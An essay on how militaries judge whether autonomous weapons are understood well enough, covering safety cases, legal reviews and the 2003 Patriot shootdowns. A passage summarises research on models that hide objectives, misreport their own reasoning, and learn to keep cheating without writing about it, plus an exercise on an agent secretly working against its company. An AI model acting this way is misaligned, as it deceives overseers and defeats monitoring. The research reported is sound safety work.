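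Cruise's estimate covers only repeats of that one failure, which the new software was meant to prevent, and not other serious surprises. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, and the company considered this accident the most severe in its history. If no other surprise was comparably severe, Good's formula gives a rate of about one new type of serious surprise every five million miles. An estimate based on a single event is very rough, but this rate is 2 to 20 times higher than the one Cruise calculated, and fixing the pullover would not have reduced it.

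## Whether prediction is enough without explanation

Suppose a military force has tested a drone in hundreds of trials, validated its simulator, questioned experts and searched for surprises. It may be able to predict how often the drone will pick a wrong target, even though nobody can explain how the software tells a tank from a bus. Some people think a good record justifies using the drone anyway. Others reply that without an explanation, nobody can know when the drone will stop performing as well as it did before.

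### Predictability and understandability

Holland Michel's 2020 study for UNIDIR separates predictability (whether a system does what people expect) from understandability (whether people can make sense of its reasons). *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also separates predictability from reliability, because failures can be predictable. For example, a drone that always fails in fog is unreliable in fog, but a force can predict the failures and keep it on the ground. A drone can also be fairly reliable but hard to predict, if it fails in 1 percent of missions and nobody can find the reason or tell beforehand which missions will fail.

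Even a drone whose every response is known can take an unforeseen route. Holland Michel's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators can't know what it will do inside, because they don't know what it will find there. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He thinks people should try to predict what the drone will do in a given situation. The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in a formula:

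P(error) = Σ P(situation) × P(error | situation)

If a drone makes errors more often in dust than in clear air, a force can recalculate the drone's overall error rate for a dustier country without knowing why dust causes errors, as long as dust has the same effect in both places.

For some systems, the second factor in the formula is hard to determine. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes large language models as hard to predict even when they work as designed, particularly in long exchanges and new conditions, though thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of Holland Michel's study, acknowledged that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a required level of predictability or understandability.

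### The case for relying on a record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Alex John London uses this example in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that careful testing can justify using something nobody can explain.

Philosophers call a general version of this argument computational reliabilism. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can trust the results of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the argument to machine learning. On this view, an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, and nobody has to trace how the algorithm did so.

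Computational reliabilism requires more than a series of successes. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, analysis of whether results hold up when conditions change, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Expert knowledge is partly about how things work, so the view still involves some explanation.

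A reliable source can also justify a belief without justifying an action. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a medical version of the argument in which doctors may believe a reliable system's recommendations, but should still assess them before acting. Similarly, if a targeting system that is right 95 percent of the time identifies a vehicle as a tank, an operator is justified in believing that it is probably a tank, but not in firing at it, because there is a 5 percent chance that it is a bus.

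Wood argues that soldiers who can predict when a weapon will work and when it won't, and who act on that knowledge, can use it responsibly without knowing why it works or fails. He thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its mistakes. When a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. When an operator is supervising, a short explanation may leave out the factor behind a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read. He also worries that explanations could make forces think operators need less training with each system. His argument assumes that forces act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning after they deploy it.

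### The case for requiring an explanation

A team can count a drone's mistakes without knowing what causes them, so *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) goes too far when it claims that people cannot control or measure what they do not understand. Its better argument is that people can't measure what they do not know to measure. For instance, a team that has never considered heat won't record the temperature of the ground during its trials.

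How much explanation matters also depends on how rare failures have to be. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that when failures must be rarer than tests can confirm, engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, so they would surround the learned software with simpler devices that engineers do understand, rather than call for better explanations. They acknowledge that some of these devices would need AI too, because a device that keeps a car away from other vehicles has to detect them first.

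Explanations also help after a failure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that people struggle to diagnose failures when they can't explain a system's decisions. If a drone attacks a bus and nobody knows why, engineers can retrain it until it recognises that bus, but they won't know which other vehicles are in danger.

### Moving a weapon to a new theatre

Suppose a drone finds tanks with a thermal camera. In 400 trials in a cool, wooded country, it picked a wrong target 8 times, or 2 percent of the time. The military now wants to use it in a desert, where the sand at noon may be as hot as a tank's engine, which never happened in the trials.

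Whether hot sand matters depends on how the software works. It might recognise the shape of a tank, or it might look for a hot patch on cool ground. Both explanations fit the record, and if both predict a 2 percent error rate in the woods, another 4,000 trials there would not help to tell them apart. Suppose the engineers think there is a 70 percent chance that the software uses shape, in which case it would still err 2 percent of the time over hot sand. If it uses heat, they expect it to err 40 percent of the time. The probability of an error at noon in the desert is then

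0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.134

If the force flies ten trials over hot sand without an error, the probability that the software relies on heat falls from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent, and the probability of an error falls to about 2.1 percent.

The force only knew to fly the trials because somebody had an idea about how the software might work, although a reliabilist could say that the trials settled the question. A desert differs from a forest in thousands of ways, and no force can test them all. An explanation helps the force choose which differences to test, but it can't replace the tests, because knowing that the software looks for hot patches doesn't show how often it will be wrong. The engineers' explanation may also be wrong. If the software actually looks for the plume of hot exhaust, ten trials on calm days won't show what happens in wind.

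Medicines can also have unexpected effects when doctors give them to new groups of patients. Thalidomide seemed to be a safe sedative for adults, but it caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Unlike a medicine, a drone may also face an enemy who deliberately tries to defeat it. For example, an enemy who suspects that the drone looks for hot patches can put heaters in a field.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes treating opaque military systems somewhat like working dogs, with handlers who know them well. A handler can often predict what a dog will do without knowing anything about its brain. Wood also borrows a division of trust into reliability, capability, sincerity and ethics. A system can be reliable and capable at finding vehicles while taking no account of the civilians next to them. He adds that the same drone may deserve trust from an army fighting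 another army but not from a peacekeeping force.

Wood accepts that the comparison with animals is imperfect, and it seems weakest when a weapon moves to a new environment. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years in almost every climate, but a handler who has trained with a drone only in a forest has no special insight into what it will do over hot sand. Unlike a dog, a drone can also change overnight through a software update.

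### Whether explanations help people predict

Few studies test directly whether an explanation helps people predict a system's behavior. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had 32 students predict the answers of two kinds of AI model, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that used census details to judge whether a person had a high income. In one test, students studied examples of a model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases, before and after seeing explanations. In another, they saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to an edited version. The researchers included enough cases the model got wrong that students could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

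Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. Across both tests, the only clear improvement came from LIME, which lists how much each detail of a case pushed the model towards its answer. On the census data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points from an average of 71 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On film reviews, the five methods changed accuracy by between −2 and +4 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from chance.

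Even the LIME result could be luck. If explanations had no effect, a single comparison would look this strong about 1.4 percent of the time, but at least one of ten independent comparisons would do so about 13 percent of the time. The students' ratings of the explanations also did not predict which ones helped. If an operator says an explanation is clear, an assessor therefore shouldn't take that as evidence that the operator can predict what the drone will do.

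People can also predict a model better and still fail to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw a model's estimates of New York apartment prices. The model used either two or eight details about each apartment, and some participants could see how it calculated its estimates. Those who saw the calculation with two details predicted the estimates better. But participants who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

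An operator supervising a drone most needs to notice mistakes, so this second result is a reason to be cautious about simply adding explanations to the operator's screen. Neither experiment involved weapons or trained operators, and apartment buyers rarely have to decide within five seconds. Wood gives an example of how an explanation can mislead even someone with time to study it. Two maps showed which parts of a picture of a dog an image classifier had used as evidence, one for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. The maps looked almost the same.

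### Examining a model's internals and written reasoning

Researchers can also look for explanations inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which the internal evidence showed was false. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

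In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment can't show how much access to the internals contributed, because there were few teams and the successful ones also had the training data. But it suggests that assessors should ask developers for more than the chance to question the model.

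Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives assessors something easier to read. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from such evidence. Written reasoning can be incomplete, however. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Assessors therefore have good reason to investigate if a model's reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, but not finding one there is weak evidence that no such plan exists.

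Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that they caught more cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's reasoning than by looking at its actions alone. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability. Assessors therefore need to measure monitorability again for each new model, just as they would revalidate a simulator after a change.

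None of this applies directly to the thermal drone, which writes no reasoning. Its engineers could examine which parts of an image affect its choices, use that explanation to predict whether heating or cooling those parts of the scene would change a choice, and test the prediction in a trial.

### How a safety case records doubts

The engineer who understands a drone's thermal camera is usually not the commander who decides where the drone flies. A safety case can pass on what the engineer knows to the commander, as long as it also passes on the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework organises a safety case as a tree of claims, each supported by evidence or by more specific claims. Side claims state why each step is valid. The framework records doubts, called defeaters, in the same tree, and the argument isn't sound until somebody has refuted or otherwise dealt with each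 one.

The main claim might be that the thermal drone identifies tanks accurately enough in the desert. The supporting claim is that it identified them accurately enough in 400 trials in the woods, and the side claim is that the woods are similar enough to the desert. The possibility that hot sand hides a tank is a defeater of the side claim.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, connect this kind of argument to the strength of knowledge. They mark a claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise as uncertain. To count as strong, the evidence must point consistently in one direction, have an uncontroversial interpretation, come from a trusted source, and result from recognised methods. Where A is the supporting claim and B the side claim, the main claim C follows this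 rule:

C = A if B is true; otherwise C is uncertain

If the woods are nothing like the desert, B is false and C is rightly uncertain, because bad evidence that the drone works is not evidence that it fails. An ordinary "A and B" would make C false. The rule also prevents more trials in the woods from making up for doubts about hot sand.

When knowledge is weak, Hafver and colleagues let assessors treat a claim as an assumption if they can enforce it or reliably detect when it stops being true. The force could assume the ground was cool if it flew the drone only at night and measured the temperature before each mission. They say that any remaining uncertainty makes the main claim uncertain, but this doesn't follow if a claim has two independent supports and only one is in doubt. They demonstrate the method on software that looks for cracks in photographs but have not yet tested it on real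 cases.

### A polished case that nobody understands

A force could fill in every box of such a diagram without the commander understanding any of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is becoming more likely. They argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now developers are under pressure to release systems quickly, and AI can write documents that look coherent even if nobody understands their subject.

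The same problem arises when a commander asks an AI system to summarise the case. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) compares relying on software with relying on a colleague. A colleague who approves a test report can answer questions about it and face punishment for negligence. Colleagues also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas current AI systems write with about the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for their claims. Anyone who can alter the documents an AI system reads may also be able to change its conclusions.

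Barrett and colleagues propose a method for checking both the safety case and the person who relies on it. They want the decision-maker to understand four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to make. A commander could fully understand the first three and still answer the wrong question, for example by deciding whether to fly the drone at noon when it would be just as useful at night.

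The people who know the system first write a shared account, which they call an Understanding Basis, and show that it passes four tests.

- **Internal coherence.** The argument has to be valid, support its main claim and survive attempts to defeat it. An account of the drone would fail if one chapter assumed that an operator approves every attack and another assumed that the radio is off.
- **Ties to evidence.** Claims have to rest on evidence whose origin people can check. Barrett and colleagues call this tethering.
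- **Simplifications that are true enough.** Every model leaves something out, so the writers have to identify its deliberate inaccuracies and show that they don't mislead for this decision. Treating the ground as one uniform temperature might be good enough at night but not at noon, when rocks and sand differ.
- **Fit with outside knowledge.** The writers compare the account with other safety cases and other fields, and explain any differences.

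Passing the first test too easily can be a bad sign. Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for an account that is consistent because its writers left out awkward facts. They suggest checking whether the writers glossed over dissenting experts, or whether the case works only because somebody drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A safety case for the drone might look consistent because its writers treated the weather as outside the system.

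### Testing the person who decides

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough for the decision. The claim needs evidence of five abilities for each of the four things to be understood. A commander might demonstrate them like this for the argument that the drone is safe:

| Ability | What the commander might have to do |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe in their own words why the force thinks the drone can identify tanks |
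| Reason | Trace how that conclusion follows from the trials and where it depends on cool ground |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if the drone moved to a desert |
| Challenge | Suggest a reason the trials might mislead that is not in the summary |
| Revise | Say what would have to change if the drone failed over hot sand |

Some of the proposed tests are harder to pass by repeating a document. The decision-maker might have to defend the case without AI help, or respond to an automated analysis that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw. Barrett and colleagues suspect the ability to predict will be particularly important. For example, a commander who expects the same error rate in the desert has not understood the safety case, even if they can recite it.

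No commander can master every detail, so the method allows "warranted deference", which means relying on somebody else's understanding for a stated reason. Decision-makers also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A commander may be able to decide without knowing how the software was trained, but one who doesn't know whether any trial took place over hot ground has to find out, rely on somebody who knows, or refuse to decide. A commander who feels uneasy about the case has reason to look for a hidden assumption.

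Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a 12-week role-based exercise. A team of four, supported by a leader and the method's developer, played technical experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company. The company was considering an AI agent that writes product code, and wanted to know whether the agent might secretly work against it. The team started from a safety case by Google DeepMind, but found that its main claim covered only Google's internal use. The team eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more development and evidence.

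In the comparison with outside knowledge, a British government agency's report on insider threats led the team to notice that their case had ignored the possibility of an AI agent influencing employees or helping a malicious person get access to data. The team also noticed that the case did not show where its target of 1 in 10,000 came from. They could not finish testing the case's ties to evidence because nobody had yet gathered evidence for the new safeguards.

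The team devised personal tests covering all four things to be understood and all five abilities, but nobody took them. The exercise shows that people can write such tests, but not that those who pass understand the system or make better decisions. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, although they had worked on the shared account themselves. There was no comparison team using an ordinary safety case, so some of the improvements might have come from 12 weeks of careful thought rather than from the method.

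Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of deference, in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. If an important doubt has a 90 percent chance of being passed on at each of the three steps, it has about a 73 percent chance of reaching the chief executive. A force could test its own chain by choosing a few serious doubts from the engineers' records and asking the commander about them.

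### Making partial understanding accountable

Dykstra assumes that nobody will fully understand such systems and asks what would make partial understanding accountable. He sets six conditions. People have to state the limits of what they understand and the assumptions behind it, provide evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible, and keep the remaining unknowns visible. The understanding also has to be good enough to act on, for instance by stopping the system, and people have to keep it up to date.

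For the thermal drone, the record might show that engineers have tested it only over ground cooler than 30°C and don't know whether it relies on shape or heat. It would also include a link to the trial results, the name of the officer who accepted the risk, and an instruction for the operator to cancel the attack if the ground is hotter. Writing this record doesn't require a complete explanation of the software, but somebody has to know enough about how it might work to see that the record should include temperature.

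The last of the six conditions may be the hardest to meet, because an accurate record can become false without anyone editing it. Dykstra proposes measuring evidence linkage and invalidation latency to see whether accountability survives such changes. A force could pick a claim about the drone and check whether its staff can find the trial behind it. It could also change an assumption during an exercise, such as the software version, and time how long commanders take to learn that the old trials no longer count. If that takes three weeks and the drone flies every day, commanders will rely on an outdated understanding for three weeks.

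## How military reviews decide whether a weapon is understood well enough

Several people have to judge an autonomous weapon before it attacks anything. Designers decide what its operators can control, testers measure how well it works, lawyers check whether using it would be legal, senior officials approve it, and a commander decides whether to use it in a particular place. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, describes an imaginary drone that could go through this process. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests it recognises armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

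These figures don't show how often the drone will attack a bus. Suppose it attacks the first vehicle that it takes for a target, and is equally likely to come across any vehicle in the area. With 20 armoured vehicles and two buses, the share of its attacks that hit buses is

(2 × 0.1) / (20 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.01

or 1 percent. With two armoured vehicles and 20 buses, it is about half. Testers can measure how often the drone confuses the two, but they can't know how many buses will be on a road next spring. A commander may know about the buses, but has to rely on the testers for the error rates.

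### The legal review

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could therefore decide that Trumbull's drone is lawful to use over a desert battlefield but unlawful to use over a town while children are travelling to school.

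Article 36 sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. It also doesn't oblige a state to publish its review or let outsiders check it. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol says states have to consider a weapon's expected normal use, not every possible misuse. The review therefore depends heavily on how the developer describes normal use. If the description mentions only open desert, the reviewers may never ask how the weapon would respond to buses.

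The evidence also comes late. At the study stage there is only a design, so lawyers can do little more than say what they will need to know. This still helps, because if the designers leave out a way to restrict a drone's search area, it is hard to add one after the factory has built 5,000 drones. A review just before adoption can use test results, but by then the state has spent most of the money and may be reluctant to accept that the weapon is unlawful.

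The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate says that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews, while some that have joined it have no review procedure.

Software updates create another difficulty. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a document on lethal autonomous weapons negotiated under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states should review any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain asked for "material" instead, a standard that legal reviewers know better, and the chair later adopted the word throughout. Neither word has a numerical threshold. If an update raises the share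 of armoured vehicles that the drone recognises from 97 to 99 percent, but also raises the share of buses it mistakes for armoured vehicles from 5 to 10 percent, the engineers may call it an improvement. A lawyer should probably still call the change material, because the drone's attacks on buses will roughly double.

### American and British approval

In the United States, senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires them to review these weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition joins them for the second. Congress requires the department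 to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

Testers have to show that the weapon functions as expected in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. After engineers change the software, they test it again to make sure they haven't broken anything that worked before.

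Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The waiver is understandable, but officials are most tempted to overrate what they know when the need is urgent.

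Britain's equivalent for AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all the ministry's uses of AI, including weapons. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Under one of its principles, the relevant people must "appropriately" understand a system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. This sensibly allows an engineer and a commander to understand different things, but the principle doesn't specify how to find out that a commander's understanding is inadequate. The personal tests of Barrett and colleagues could provide a way to do this.

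| Text | What it leaves to judgement | What somebody could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Whether use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Whether a review took place |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgement, realistic tests | Whether the weapon stayed within the time and area that the commander set |
| JSP 936 | "Appropriate" understanding | Whether a project has a responsible officer and a risk assessment |
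| December 2025 UN draft | Effects that users can "adequately" anticipate and control | Whether a mission has limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks |

Most of the measurable requirements in the four texts concern whether people followed a procedure or a weapon stayed within its limits. None of the texts sets a numerical limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong thing. That seems reasonable for a rule that has to cover both a torpedo and a drone over a town, but somebody then has to choose a limit for each weapon before the tests. For Trumbull's drone, the programme might require that it mistake at most 1 percent of buses for targets, at 95 percent confidence. The drone would immediately fail that requirement, and the reason would be clear to everyone.

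### Small trials, short deadlines and secrecy

Reviewers may not get enough evidence to apply even a clear requirement. A drone that explodes when it attacks can take part in only one complete trial. If the 10 percent figure for buses came from three mistakes in 30 encounters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. Testers can get more data by flying the drone without a warhead past many different buses and recording when it would have attacked. These flights test its software, but not its fuse or its final dive.

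Simulations can add more cases, but states disagree about how much to rely on them. In the UN talks, Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence may be enough. Britain's wording seems better for a simple weapon with a long record, but it also gives a state an excuse not to mention a poor simulator.

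Deadlines are getting shorter too. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute have examined how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. During procurement, states also carry out legal reviews and specify how people will control a system. In May 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to cut the staff of its independent office for operational testing by roughly half. If engineers update a drone every two weeks and a review takes six weeks, the force will have replaced the version under review before the review ends.

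Secrecy prevents one state from learning from another's mistakes. The December 2025 draft encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial restrictions. Britain thought this sharing was the most valuable part of the provision. In a statement the United Nations recorded on 4 September 2026, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. A force that buys its drones abroad may therefore have to review software whose training data it has never seen.

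### The commander's decision before an attack

A weapon that has passed every review can still be wrong for a particular mission. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander must direct attacks only at military targets, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The law allows for uncertainty, but Trumbull explains that commanders must make a reasonable assessment in good faith, using the information they have or reasonably should have. For example, if the test report includes a warning about buses, a commander can't use not having read it as an excuse.

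Autonomy adds uncertainty about where and when an attack will happen. Trumbull considers a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. Suppose that 90 percent of its possible attacks would take place in open country and kill no civilians, while the other 10 percent would take place in a town and kill eight. The average is 0.8 civilian deaths per attack, which a commander might consider acceptable for destroying a tank. But that average hides the strike in the town, which the same commander might refuse to order if they knew it would happen there.

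The commander can often avoid the problem by narrowing the mission. Trumbull suggests flying at night, keeping the drone at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked, and using a smaller warhead near civilians. If 18 of the 20 buses in the area with two armoured vehicles are parked at schools, the exclusion zones reduce the share of attacks that are on buses from about half to 9 percent, even though the drone is no better at recognising a bus.

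These restrictions also depend on knowledge. The testers need to have tried the drone at night, when buses and tanks look different to its sensors than they do by day. The list of schools has to be correct. Flying at night protects children only if the school buses are empty, and in a war people may well use them to evacuate a town after dark.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of this process involves the Patriot, an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. Its computer classifies each object by speed, height, path and other clues. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless the crew stop it. The US Army deployed it to protect troops during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

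On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They saw what looked like a missile coming towards them, asked it electronically to identify itself, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

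The next day an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his plane. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after mistaking his plane for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that an officer had ordered the launchers to get ready but had not meant them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

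Both main weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, adds that operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying objects. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier work, he writes that the developers didn't correct this properly and that the crews' training didn't prepare them for it.

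Conditions in the field also differed from what the designers had expected. They had built the automatic mode for a heavy missile attack, when people would react too slowly. In 2003 the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Even a small chance of mistaking a plane for a missile matters when nearly everything in the sky is a friendly plane, just as the drone's errors matter more on a road full of buses.

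The British inquiry found several smaller differences. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. They hadn't loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The crew had trained on generic threats. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

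How safe the Patriot seemed depended on what people counted. Patriots shot at two friendly planes in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a battery. But of the 11 objects that Patriots shot at, two, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft with crews rather than enemy missiles. The lower figure matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly, while the higher one is more useful to an officer deciding whether to let the system fire by itself.

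The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, with all nine engagements successful or probably so. It blamed the shootdowns on poor identification, poor links between air defence units, and largely automatic operation by operators trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. Hawley is wary of treating a human in charge as a safeguard, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. The Tornado's destruction supports him, because a crew was in charge and did what it had been trained to do.

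Trials and exercises had already revealed the problem, so more trials alone would not have solved it. The military lacked a process for stopping or restricting the system's use once a weakness was known. Even today, a system like the Patriot may fall under Directive 3000.09's exemption from senior review for defending bases. If so, senior reviewers would have no chance to catch such a weakness, although the system would still need testing and legal review.

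### What a force can do when the knowledge is weak

When reviewers conclude that they don't know enough, the sensible response depends on what information is missing. If the drone works well over open country and nobody has tested it in towns, the force can restrict it to open country. This works only if the force can enforce the restriction. A boundary on a map is easy to program, but a rule such as "no buses nearby" would depend on the drone detecting buses, which it does badly.

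If reviewers don't know a weapon's error rate, more trials are usually the best way to find out. Trials help less when reviewers are unsure what the enemy will do. For example, a thousand test flights past buses won't show whether an opponent will start painting tanks to look like buses.

When only real use can provide the evidence, the force can field the weapon in stages. Suppose it plans 20 drone missions over open country, one at a time, and will stop after the first wrong attack. If the drone's true rate of wrong attacks is 30 percent per mission, the chance of completing all 20 without a wrong attack is less than 0.1 percent, and the force will typically stop within the first few missions. At a rate of 2 percent, the drone would complete all 20 about two times in three. Launching all 20 at once would remove the protection, since a 30 percent rate would mean about six wrong attacks before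 anybody could react.

Closer supervision suits a weapon that often makes mistakes that a person can see. The operator needs enough time and some information that doesn't come from the weapon's software. The Patriot crew had a minute and a screen showing the computer's conclusion. That minute might have been enough if they had also had a working link to someone who knew where the Tornado was.

If no restriction makes the remaining doubt tolerable, the force should refuse the weapon, but refusal also carries risks. Turning off every Patriot in March 2003 would have saved three airmen but left troops exposed to nine missiles. The army could instead have kept the batteries on and made it harder for them to fire on a lone object during a week when most aircraft in the sky were friendly. Reviewers who consider only approval or refusal are likely to miss options like this.

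### Reassessing a weapon while people use it

Kwik assumes that some failures will escape every test, so he proposes iterative assessment, in which forces keep assessing a weapon after deployment. When something goes wrong, they would report it, find the cause, and change the weapon or the conditions of its use. In his hypothetical example, drones cause deaths by mistaking patterned clothing for a sign of the enemy. Investigators could then identify the pattern and warn every other unit.

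The idea's strength is that using a weapon produces evidence that no trial budget could buy. If a drone has a fault that causes a wrong attack once in 200 missions, a test of 59 missions has only about a 26 percent chance of revealing it. A force that flies 100 missions a day will see it after two days on average. Under the proposal, a commander who receives a report about a failure also can't call the next one unforeseeable.

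But the first failure kills people who had no say in the experiment. How many more people die depends on what the force does while it investigates. If the inquiry takes two weeks and the drones keep flying, the same fault will cause about seven more wrong attacks. A force that wants credit for learning from use has to be willing to ground the drones, or at least stop using them in the conditions of the accident. It should decide this before deployment, because during an offensive there will always be a reason to keep flying.

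The force also has to find out that the accident happened. A driverless taxi company can usually inspect its car afterwards, but a drone that destroys itself behind enemy lines leaves only its last images, in which the software has labelled the bus as a tank. If the force recognises only one wrong attack in five, the first one it notices will be, on average, the fifth. Reports from residents, journalists and aid workers could raise that share, but military staff may dismiss them as enemy propaganda.

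Forces can do much of their learning about an autonomous weapon before anyone gets hurt. An operator can make every decision for a drone while its software records what it would have done, and analysts can then study the cases where the operator and the software disagreed. They can also study near misses and cancelled attacks. Keeping an operator in control is slower and needs a working radio link, so it won't show how the drone behaves on its own.

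Iterative assessment therefore seems useful as an addition to testing before deployment, but not as a replacement for it. Officials who are short of time may treat it as permission to skip trials. A simple safeguard would be to ask, after each accident, whether a trial the force could feasibly have run would have revealed the fault, as earlier trials did for the Patriot.

### Should states ban weapons that nobody understands well enough?

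The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks states should sometimes have a legal duty to refuse a weapon. In 2021 it called for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons are indiscriminate. People can't direct a weapon at a military target if they can't tell what it will hit.

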